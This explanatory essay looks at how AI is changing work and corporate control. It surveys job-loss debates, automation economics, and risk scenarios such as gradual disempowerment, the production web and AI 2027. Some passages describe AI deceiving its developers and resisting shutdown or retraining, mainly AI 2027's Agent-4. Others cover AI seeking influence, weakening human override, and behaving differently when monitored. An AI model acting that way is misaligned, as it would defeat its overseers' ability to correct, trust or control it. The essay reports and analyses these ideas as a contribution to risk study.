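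Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about $1 trillion each, which gave both companies a reason to sound less alarming. But the share sale doesn't explain why Amodei soon returned to his warnings. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. Altman's new position was not merely convenient either, since Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far.

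Companies also have to speak to investors, who want proof that spending on AI pays off, and to employees, who don't want to hear that they will lose their jobs next. In 2025 Marc Benioff of Salesforce said AI had helped cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) contrasts such remarks with more recent announcements, which some companies word to satisfy both audiences. The online marketplace Etsy said its 220 job cuts in August "weren't driven by AI", but added that AI was changing the skills it needed. A spokesperson said the wording was deliberate. Microsoft's head of personnel, Amy Coleman, similarly said that AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had cut in July, but was changing how people worked. US employers nevertheless cited AI more often than any other reason for job cuts that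 month.

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to classify sentences about productivity in 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. About 95 percent of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of those that did not. The study did not distinguish between gains from helping staff and gains from replacing them.

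*Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce. A job postings-driven analysis* (2026) addresses the distinction between helping and replacing staff. The researchers scored job advertisements by whether their wording was closer to terms such as "assist" and "decision support" or to terms such as "autonomous" and "replace". These scores probably understate replacement, because companies are unlikely to tell applicants that AI will replace them. The researchers scored each advertisement as a whole, so an opening for an office assistant might count as augmentation just because the job involves assisting people.

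### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the best-known argument for preferring augmentation. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can convincingly imitate a person. Brynjolfsson, an economist, thinks developers and companies put too much effort into imitating what people already do.

His first reason is bargaining power. Workers whom a company needs can demand a share of what it earns, and their economic importance also gives them political influence. If machines can do their work, they lose both. The owners could still share the proceeds, but everyone else would be trapped, depending on the owners' goodwill with no means of changing the arrangement. Part of workers' power comes from knowledge that exists only in their heads, which a company cannot own until software contains it. According to Gizmodo, Meta recently recorded how its employees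 work to train AI to do the same tasks, which is a direct example of such a transfer.

Brynjolfsson's second reason is that augmentation creates more value. He argues that if engineers had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Robot cashiers would have saved bookshops a little money, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

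Brynjolfsson thinks companies choose automation too often because it is easier. A manager can swap a machine into one task at a time and measure the savings. A hiring gate encourages this, because it tests whether AI can do the work of one proposed employee at a time. The US tax system also favours automation. Brynjolfsson compares two businesses that each make $1 billion in profit, one with 1,000 employees and the other with none. They may owe the same corporate tax, but the first also generates payroll taxes and income tax on wages. A one-person billion-dollar company would get nearly all of the second business's tax advantage.

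*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) criticises the distinction between automation and augmentation as vague and poorly tested, and argues that the real problem is an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation. The Devin example supports the criticism that the distinction is vague, and Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that it is harder to draw in practice than in theory. But his point about bargaining power still holds, because it depends on whether a company still needs its workers, not on what the tool is called.

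### Whether competition leaves companies a choice

Even executives who would prefer to keep their staff may be unable to afford it. In a model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, companies automate too much even though they know layoffs will reduce customers' spending. A company that automates a job keeps the whole saving but loses only a fraction of the spending that disappears with the worker's wage, because its competitors lose the rest.

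Suppose ten identical companies pay $100 for each job, and AI can do the same work for $30, a saving of $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated job then costs the industry $35 in sales, but the company that automated it loses only $3.50 of that. If each further job is harder to automate, with the extra cost rising steadily from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last, each company will automate 66.5 percent of its jobs. Their combined profit would be highest if each automated 35 percent.

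At 66.5 percent, each company gains about $1.16 for every job it started with, compared with $6.13 if they all stopped at 35 percent. But a company that stops at 35 percent alone loses $3.80 per job, because its competitors' layoffs still reduce its sales. An agreement to hold back would not last, since each company would do better by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully solves the problem. In this example the tax would be $31.50 per automated job, which is the part of the lost sales that falls on competitors.

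Brynjolfsson could accept much of this, since he also thinks that markets automate too much and wants governments to change the incentives. The model is less convincing as a reason to think that augmentation can't compete, because its basic version rules augmentation out by assuming that AI only replaces workers and never lets a company produce more. The assumption about spending also matters, because workers whom a bookkeeping firm lays off probably spent very little of their wages on bookkeeping. The loss to that industry would therefore be far smaller than in the example, though other industries would lose sales. If a company can use AI and its existing staff to offer something new, as Amazon did with bookselling, competition may also push its rivals to do the same.

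## Scenarios in which handing firms to AI ends in loss of human control

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, competing companies automate more jobs than is good for any of them and lose sales as a result. Some writers on AI risk think that similar competition could cause people to lose control of the companies altogether. Most of their scenarios describe sensible business decisions, such as letting software set prices or approve loans, that eventually leave nobody able to change course, even without an AI revolt.

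### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of this argument. It covers culture and government as well as the economy, and it does not require any AI system to want power or disobey its owner.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its output for over a century. A café sells coffee that people like because they have money to spend, and they have money mainly because businesses need their work. People also steer companies deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and their choice of employer. The researchers think the unplanned influence people have through working and spending matters more, but is easy to overlook because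 nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

The argument's next premise is that AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate. If AI can do that too, displaced workers will have few other jobs to move into. They will also lose the power to stop a firm from doing harm by refusing to take part. Today, a chemical company that wants to dump waste in a river needs employees who will do it and keep quiet, and it may struggle to recruit more if word gets out. With AI workers it would have neither problem, unless their developer had trained them to refuse.

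Competition then rewards each replacement. A company that insists on strict human oversight decides more slowly than rivals that don't, and may eventually go out of business. (McKinsey also warns against slowing agents to human speed, but presents this as advice.) Copying software costs less than training people, and companies that employ people have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules that don't apply to AI. A law firm that expects AI to do its junior work in five years may also stop hiring juniors now, and in 15 years it may have no senior lawyers who can check the AI.

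The last premise is that the parts of society reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as some oil-rich states do. Even a remedy such as a universal basic income, which would let people keep buying things, can make them more dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

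Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

Neither outcome has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that test, a shop whose agents set every price is still under human control if the owner could take over pricing tomorrow, but that control is much closer to being lost if nobody remembers how to price the stock.

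### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) follows a group of companies through such a process. "Multipolar" means that many companies or AI systems share power, with none of them dominating. The main story goes as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, messages and office relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
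2. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.
3. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another because they close deals faster. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies.
4. The software learns to do engineering, including upgrades to itself. Within a few years almost all the human workers have left, with generous payoffs.
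5. Banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
6. People eventually realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

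The law fails at the fifth step because, under US competition policy, a company's conduct is judged largely by whether it harms consumers. With goods cheap and plentiful, consumers in this scenario seem to be doing very well.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, advises looking at the structure of the market, such as whether it has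 monopolies or unions, rather than at particular firms.

The story assumes that companies adopt whatever is most efficient. One reviewer of the essay objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. McKinsey's estimate that 89 percent of organisations still work as they did in the industrial age supports the point about inefficiency. The third step is much harder than the first two. Until robots can build and repair almost anything, automated firms will still need mines, power stations and hauliers that employ people, and those people can refuse to supply them.

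In a 2024 essay quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, Critch estimates a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, on top of other risks from AI. This figure is his personal judgement, and no scenario, including the production web, can establish it.

### Targets that drift from what people want

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) focuses more on what companies' software aims at than on how fast companies automate. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade a customer than to help her work out what is true, because a sale shows up in the data the same day.

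Companies already have this problem when they judge a support agent by how many cases it "deflects", since that count can include customers who gave up. A manager who notices can switch to a better measure, such as whether the customer complains again within a month, but the agent may then learn to make complaining harder. Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while. He expects the systems to eventually become too complex for anyone to correct by reasoning, so that corrections will also come from trial and error against some other measurable target.

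He expects companies that pursue profit in this way to end up mostly manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Their shareholders will look richer on paper, but when they try to use the money to change something, advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for some time.

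People distorted targets long before AI, so this scenario is the most familiar, but it also needs an argument that the problem will get much worse. Christiano argues that AI will improve faster at measurable goals than at the judgement people use to notice the distortion. This is plausible where results take years to appear, as with the effect of a bank's lending on a town, but less so for a refund on a broken lamp, because the customer knows straight away whether she got it.

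The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well as long as doing so earns them trust, and stop when people can no longer recover from a widespread failure. One of his examples is an automated corporation that may "just take the money and run".

### A takeover scenario for comparison

In a takeover scenario, AI systems with goals of their own seize control from people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional AI developer, OpenBrain, that runs 300,000 copies of a model, Agent-4, as a "corporation within a corporation". Training has rewarded Agent-4 for results more reliably than for honesty. Its goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it hides them because OpenBrain would otherwise retrain it.

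In the scenario, researchers find signs of the deception, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The model then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. By 2029 managers elsewhere in the economy are performing "a charade of doing their job". In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In November 2025, they clarified that 2027 had been the most likely year in their forecasts for AI to match human abilities generally, but that their median dates were somewhat later. A follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind.

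The managers in *AI 2027* lose control, as the board members in Critch's story do, but for a different reason. Agent-4 plans to deceive OpenBrain, and an investigator who could read its goals would discover the plan. In gradual disempowerment, the same investigator might find that every system was doing what its owner had asked.

### What each scenario assumes

| Scenario | What must be true of AI | What must be true of companies |
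| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual disempowerment | It does nearly all mental work better or more cheaply than people, though it may be obedient | Those that drop human oversight outcompete those that keep it, and nobody stops them |
| Production web | It can manage and engineer, and robots can build almost anything | They can supply one another without human-run firms, and their boards cannot agree to slow down |
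| *What failure looks like*, first half | It gets much better at hitting measurable targets than people are at noticing the side effects | They keep rewarding a target after it has stopped serving its purpose |
| *AI 2027*, takeover ending | It has goals of its own, hides them and outwits the people and software monitoring it | One leading developer keeps using a model it has reason to distrust |

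*AI 2027* makes the strongest assumptions about AI of these scenarios and depends least on what ordinary companies do. Agent-4 would take over even if a regional bank had a person approve every loan. The bank's choice matters more in the gradual scenarios, which assume that competition forces companies to give up oversight. If many such banks stayed profitable, that assumption would be wrong.

### Can owners and customers withdraw?

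Customers can currently shop elsewhere and owners can switch the software off, which is the obvious objection to these scenarios. Maor Shlomo of Base44, for example, shut down his support bot after two weeks.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that hold back will lose to those that don't, and that consumers without wages will have little spending to withdraw. They also don't think that owning shares will necessarily protect people. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

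Christiano gave another reply in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they will have no other way to get it done, and the AI system will be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change. In one version of Critch's story, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who need them to survive.

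Christiano's reply and Critch's civil war scenario concern a late stage, when most of the economy already depends on AI. They don't explain why owners wouldn't pull back earlier, when a company could still rehire. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model explains this better, because in it a company that holds back alone loses money. Owners can withdraw at any time but have good reason not to. But the model applies only where AI is cheaper. A company whose agents make expensive mistakes can save money by rehiring people.

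### Can the law stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their work. But they expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps. Companies will try harder to evade a rule the more it cuts their profits, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind.

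This is a reason to make rules international, but it does not show that rules fail. Critch himself cites research on industries where competition raised safety standards. Companies also follow many expensive laws, including tax and safety laws, without moving all their production abroad.

Legal scholars disagree about whether AI systems should have companies of their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp", as part of a scheme for assigning liability. It considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources until AI controlled much of the economy. It replies that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that preventing disempowerment is a job for politics. This reply addresses inequality better than loss of control, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people's political influence to weaken too. Jerry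 Davis's proposal to bar non-human owners and directors would be safer on this point, but human directors could still approve whatever the software recommends.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also looks beyond the AI systems. It assigns governments and others much of the work of managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs, because no single agent or event causes a gradual loss of control.

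### Would honest agents warn their owners?

An AI system is aligned if it does what the people it works for want. Christiano objects to Critch's story on the grounds that an aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board where the company was heading. He also asks why a company that served its shareholders would try to maximise production when it could use the proceeds for whatever they wanted.

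Critch replies that the board will already have told the AI to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down and its rivals had dropped theirs. The AI might warn the directors that it will serve them less well without the meetings, and they might tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board would prefer all the others to slow down, but the boards have no agreement to do so.

Christiano sees a standard example of misalignment in an AI that keeps the directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. He therefore thinks the way to prevent Critch's scenario is to build AI that does what its owner wants. Critch thinks work on agreements between companies and between governments would help more.

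Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose one company reinvests 99 percent of its income while another reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people. If both earn the same return, the second will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, so it will be smaller but will still survive. Christiano thinks the cost is low enough for humane companies to survive indefinitely. Critch agrees that it is tiny in the long run, but thinks that ignoring human interests could give a company a larger advantage early on, through a series of gains each too small to alarm a regulator.

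Honest AI would help governments more than boards, because a government can stop all its companies from automating too much, while a director can't stop other companies. Other critics of Critch's story point out that the United States, its main allies and China account for roughly 40 percent of the world's economy and a larger share of its AI and computing industries. These governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. If their own AI advisers warned them honestly, only a few governments would have to reach an agreement. The deadly ending of the production web is therefore hard to believe if AI is reliably honest. Relative disempowerment is harder to rule out, because people might be rich enough not to object.

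The objection does not apply to *AI 2027*, because the AI in that scenario is lying. OpenBrain's human researchers give the warning instead, and the committee overrules them.

### Tests and revisions since 2025

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the broadest criticism of the gradual scenarios. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict well before AI can replace most people, because people act on what they believe is coming. Depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may strike, or elect a government that restricts it, whether or not they are right about the technology.

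Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, including protest and regulation, but argue that it will weaken as companies and governments come to need people less. Their disagreement with Jedlička is largely about timing. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so a backlash is more likely to change the outcome if it comes early than if it comes 20 years later. Jedlička makes a good case that opposition will come early but does not show that it will succeed.

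*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models the central loop in Kulveit and colleagues' argument on a smaller scale, with one person and an AI system that only gives advice. The advice can change how much influence the system has over the person later. For example, a manager who gets good results from following an agent's pricing suggestions may check the next ones less carefully. Refusing to let agents act on their own would therefore not be enough to keep people in control.

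*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real-world use of AI. It counts deference to AI as disempowering only when it has effects such as leaving people with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. By this standard, a finance director who accepts an agent's correct figures has not been disempowered. The study uses competition to connect its findings to the larger argument about loss of human control. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, their work could spread through the economy even if it reflects human values less well.

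*The Veto Variable* (2026) blurs the distinction between gradual and takeover scenarios by treating people's power to override an AI system as an obstacle to that system's goal, whatever the goal is. A purchasing agent whose only goal is to keep the warehouse full would do slightly better if nobody could cancel its orders. On this account, an AI system could have a reason to weaken human control even without a hostile goal or pressure from competitors.

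None of this work measures how much control companies have already given up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. The first measure would have the same counting problem as Gartner's forecast about agents' decisions. Spending should be easier to track, because companies already record their payments and could note whether a person approved each one.

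## Industry stages and risk scenarios compared

Consultancies and writers on AI risk describe much of the same handover of work to AI, but they divide it into different steps and describe different outcomes. Four stages are enough to compare their accounts: AI as a tool, AI as a colleague, AI operating under supervision, and AI running the firm.

Two finer scales for AI agents roughly fit the four stages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's remaining role. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe five levels they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil, with nicknames for how closely people are involved.

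| Stage | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) | People's involvement (Zheng and colleagues) | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI as a tool | Operator | "Hands on" or "instructions on" | A person decides everything |
| AI as a colleague | Collaborator or consultant | "Eyes on" | A person approves the agent's actions or can reverse them |
| AI under supervision | Approver | "Mind on" | Agents decide within goals and limits that people set, and people handle exceptions |
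| AI running the firm | Observer | "Mind off" | Agents decide everything within policies that people approved beforehand |

The labels are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for a person whose advice the agent seeks, while one of the ladders collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses it for an AI that helps only when a person calls on it.

The organisations interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) normally had people review AI output before acting on it, and none described giving AI more autonomy than that. Yet AI agents on Salesforce's help line already finish most calls without an employee.

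### A claims department climbs the ladder

McKinsey says insurers are "reinventing claims" but gives no details, so this example is invented. An insurer receives 60,000 home insurance claims a year. Its 100 claims handlers each settle 600 claims and cost $60,000 a year, or $100 per claim.

**AI as a tool.** A claims handler asks the AI to summarise a plumber's report on a burst pipe and draft a letter. She reads both, decides whether the policy covers the damage and sets the payment. She can correct most errors on the spot, but if the summary leaves out the plumber's remark about old rust, she could pay a claim that the policy excludes. Handlers work about 11 percent faster, so the insurer doesn't replace ten who leave. To stop using the AI, it would need to hire ten people, whom the 90 experienced handlers still there could train.

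**AI as a colleague.** An agent now opens each claim, asks for photographs, checks the policy, looks up repair prices and proposes a payment. A handler accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Sixty handlers are enough, because each can handle 1,000 claims a year. A person still checks every claim, but the check can become a formality. If the agent is right 98 percent of the time, a handler who approves everything will approve only 20 wrong proposals a year and may never hear about most of them. Going back would mean hiring 40 people and accepting months of slow service. The longer-serving handlers could teach them, but colleagues who joined recently may never have assessed a claim from scratch.

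**AI under supervision.** Agents settle 50,000 claims of up to $10,000 by themselves and pass the other 10,000, which are larger or look suspicious, to ten people to decide. Two more people review a sample of 1,000 of the claims that agents settled. A claim that an agent wrongly treats as ordinary has a one in 50 chance of being in that sample. Otherwise the insurer will probably learn of the error only if the customer complains.

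Zheng and colleagues expect failures at this level to come more often from bad design than from bad execution. For example, a limit of $10,000 per claim does not stop an agent from paying the same fraudster $9,000 ten times. To return to human claims handling, the insurer would have to hire 88 handlers and would have only 12 people to train them. If training took six months, the insurer would pay the new handlers about $2.6 million before they could work at full speed.

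**AI running the firm.** Agents also set the $10,000 limit, choose the repair companies, decide which claims to sample and change policy prices. Once a year the directors approve general rules, such as keeping the cost of claims to at most 65 percent of premiums. At Feng and colleagues' "observer" level, the directors can read the agents' logs and use an emergency off-switch, but they can't change a decision.

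If the directors used the switch, about 1,150 new claims would arrive each week with nobody to handle them. The insurer would need 100 handlers, and if its competitors had automated years earlier, few experienced ones would be looking for work. It would also have to pay them $6 million a year, which its premiums might no longer cover. The directors would still have the legal right to take back control, but doing so could bankrupt the company.

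### What each side expects

Most risk scenarios are not written as stages of a company's development. An exception is "pyramid replacement", which Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, use to describe AI working its way up a large office-based company:

1. The company hires fewer people for entry-level jobs.
2. It stops hiring for those jobs and cuts hiring at the next level.
3. It lays off its most junior staff, perhaps during a recession, and starts to need fewer managers.
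4. AI does almost every job.
5. Only the top executives remain.
6. At a few companies, the board replaces the executives too.

Drago and Laine call the last step their most speculative. They think long-term planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. They also say that top executives, who would decide which staff to keep, would naturally keep only themselves.

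Business predictions can sound as radical as the risk scenarios. Microsoft expects agents to become "the primary producers of work", and Bohnsack and de Wet write that in an autonomous business "humans become the add-on". The main difference is that the business writers expect people to still make the final decisions.

| Stage | Industry writers expect | Risk authors expect | Industry writers tend to leave out | Risk authors tend to leave out |
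| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI as a tool | Staff do the same work faster | Companies hire fewer juniors, though people are still necessary | Where future senior staff will learn the work | Companies that gain little and go no further |
| AI as a colleague | People direct agents and make the important decisions | People start to slow the agents down, and junior jobs disappear | Approvals that become a formality | The time people spend correcting agents, and customers who want to deal with a person |
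| AI under supervision | Small teams oversee many agents and handle exceptions | Companies with less oversight win, and their software drifts away from what people want | Error rates, and how to restore human control | Lawsuits and expensive mistakes that make oversight profitable |
| AI running the firm | Agents run daily business while people set goals and keep final authority | Boards can no longer judge or reverse what companies do, and in takeover scenarios AI resists them | Whether people can still use an authority they rarely exercise | What full automation costs, and how companies reach it despite laws and opposition |

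Drago and Laine are a partial exception, since they say that high costs, regulation, trade unions and sceptical managers could all slow the process.

### Where they agree

Both sides expect competition to drive adoption, the remaining staff to move into supervision, and layers of the company to disappear. McKinsey imagines one manager with a small team directing hundreds of agents, which is close to Drago and Laine's company with only top executives.

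The two accounts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues cite business scholars, including Erik Brynjolfsson, when they argue that AI will come to make better and faster commercial decisions. If agents stay too unreliable or expensive for most work, both accounts will be wrong for the same reason.

Both also say little about whether capable people will want the supervisory jobs. McKinsey warns that companies could quickly lose their best staff if people only check AI's work. At the insurer, the two employees who review samples may be the first to leave, although the company depends on them to find errors.

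### Does delegation stop where people choose?

Industry writers treat the degree of human control as a management decision. According to Fortune (2025), organisations "must decide when humans stay in the loop". Feng and colleagues similarly call autonomy a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow task.

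ExxonMobil limits what its agents can do on their own. Zheng and colleagues describe one system that could find and repair gaps in drilling data by itself, but a person has to approve important repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out some tasks itself, but the company only lets it give advice, partly because nobody can undo a mistake about the size of equipment once the equipment is in the well. ExxonMobil's framework also lets managers take permissions away, which the consultancies' maturity models don't include.

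The risk papers argue in reply that competition will leave managers no choice. Their argument gets stronger as agents take over more of the work. Suppose a claim takes four days to prepare and then waits one day for approval. Dropping the approval cuts the customer's wait from five days to four. Once agents can prepare the claim in minutes, dropping the approval cuts the wait from a day to minutes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect at AI developers, where each further handover speeds up the work more than the last.

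Whether companies give in to this pressure probably depends on who pays for mistakes. ExxonMobil pays when equipment is the wrong size, so caution saves it money. If the insurer's agents wrongly refuse a $3,000 claim, the customer bears the loss unless she complains and wins. Competition is therefore more likely to reduce human checks at the insurer, unless regulators or courts make it pay for wrongful refusals.

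Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Certification would protect a cautious insurer only if its competitors needed certificates too. The level also matters less if people approve an agent's actions without thinking. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to succeed may be about as risky as one that needs none.

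### Are failures mistakes or conflicts of aim?

Industry writers mostly expect mistakes. McKinsey says things will go wrong and wants a named person to make sure the company learns when they do. Bohnsack and de Wet warn that an autonomous business can spread errors quickly. Writers on AI risk worry more about the goals of the AI or the company using it.

Suppose the insurer's agents start refusing more valid claims than its handlers did. There are several possible reasons:

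- The agents misread an exclusion in the policy. The insurer can correct their instructions.
- The insurer rewards agents for closing cases, and refusing a claim closes it quickly. Christiano's scenario starts with this kind of problem. The insurer needs a better measure.
- The directors want to pay out less, and the agents obey. The software works as intended, and the conflict is between the insurer and its customers. Human handlers might have objected or told a journalist.
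- The agents have an aim of their own and avoid refusing the claims that people are likely to check. This is the possibility that takeover scenarios take furthest.

Any of these causes could produce the same rise in refusals, so the insurer can't identify the cause by counting errors. It could compare claims that the agents expect a person to check with claims that they don't. A higher refusal rate among claims they don't expect to be checked would be a warning, although the insurer would first have to make sure the two groups were otherwise similar. Equal rates would offer only limited reassurance, because Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour.

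Feng and colleagues take both kinds of failure seriously. They worry about simple errors that build up over many steps, and they ask how a misaligned agent might persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

### Is the problem the firm's or society's?

If one insurer dismisses 88 handlers, they can apply to its competitors. If every insurer does the same, the handlers have to look for work in other industries, and if most industries do too, they may not find any. Each insurer's plan can be sensible in all three cases, because its costs and savings may look much the same.

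McKinsey lists regulation and public acceptance among the factors that will affect how fast companies adopt agents, but does not discuss how widespread adoption would affect the public. This omission isn't a denial of the risk, since executives read McKinsey for advice on running a company. Some large companies acknowledge a version of the risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes IBM's concern that agents could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently. It also quotes Palantir's view that AI is easiest to defend when it assists people instead of replacing them. But these statements are about individuals and particular decisions, not an economy that no longer needs most people's work.

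In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch argues that the problem needs work both from developers, who can give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, and from society, which can reduce the competitive pressure on companies. A careful insurer could require such preferences in the agents it buys, but it cannot reduce the competitive pressure alone.

The risk authors often leave out the costs that decide whether a company automates at all. Drago and Laine's main example assumes that by 2030 an AI system does a junior employee's work better and faster for $10,000 a year. At that price, the insurer would save $50,000 for each handler it replaces. But if the system overpaid by $1,000 on 50 of that handler's 600 claims, the saving would disappear. More accurate models would weaken this objection, and models have been improving quickly. But Jedlička points out that the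 gradual scenarios assume this progress will continue uninterrupted.

### Questions that evidence can help answer

Companies' experience so far cannot show what would happen if AI did nearly all work. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Healthy wages today would therefore be compatible with their scenario. But both accounts also make claims about how companies and agents behave, and existing evidence bears on five of them:

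- Did earlier promises of automation come true? If companies that tried to remove people from factories and offices stopped partway, their reasons may show whether managers chose to stop or the technology failed.
- Can agents run a business? Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent alone and then adding human help until it succeeds. For a business, the result would show how much of the work people still have to do.
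- Do companies that adopt AI replace their staff? Both accounts expect whole layers to disappear, so jobs and hiring should fall at these companies, especially for juniors, and profits should eventually rise.
- Who takes responsibility when an agent causes harm? If vendors and their customers can both avoid paying, they have less reason to keep people in control.
- Does supervision work when a few people oversee many agents that are usually right? Industry writers need the answer to be yes. If people miss serious errors or approve nearly everything, a company can lose control in practice while its organisation chart still shows a person in charge.

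## Lights-out factories

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant, or part of one, that can run for a time with no workers on the production floor. The name comes from the idea that robots can work without lighting. Manufacturers have tried to run production without workers since at least 1980, so factories have the longest record of how plans for near-total automation turn out.

### An unattended shift, line or plant

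A company that claims lights-out production may have achieved any of three things:

- In an unattended shift, people prepare the machines during the day and leave them running overnight or through a weekend.
- On an unattended line, one process runs from start to finish without workers, sometimes for weeks, while people work elsewhere in the building.
- In an unattended plant, nobody works on any production floor, from the arrival of raw materials to the packing of finished goods.

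Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of compressed-air equipment, has run unattended shifts since about 2005, according to Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023). During the day, staff set up computer-controlled lathes and check that they cut each part correctly. At night, a feeder pushes metal bars into the lathe, which cuts them, and a robot passes the finished parts to cameras that check their dimensions. The system can adjust for a worn tool. If a tool breaks, it can stop the machine or set the bad parts aside. An operator at home sees the fault on a phone and decides whether to drive in. In the early years, the machines phoned an employee, who had to get up and restart them.

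People therefore still do much of the work, though at other times or in other places. They write and test the programs, repair the machines, decide what to do with parts of doubtful quality, bring in material and ship the goods. When the 3D-printing company Athena 3D installed a robot to empty its printers overnight, it doubled its output of parts and moved its technicians to quality control, maintenance and managing the process.

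Siemens' *Lights-out factory* recommends a "lights-sparse" factory, where some areas or phases run without workers, to manufacturers whose products are complex or come in many variants. Siemens sells software for both kinds of factory, so it has little reason to understate what fully lights-out factories can do. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American trade association AMT, also describes lights-out processes as more realistic for most manufacturers than whole lights-out plants.

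### Which work suits it

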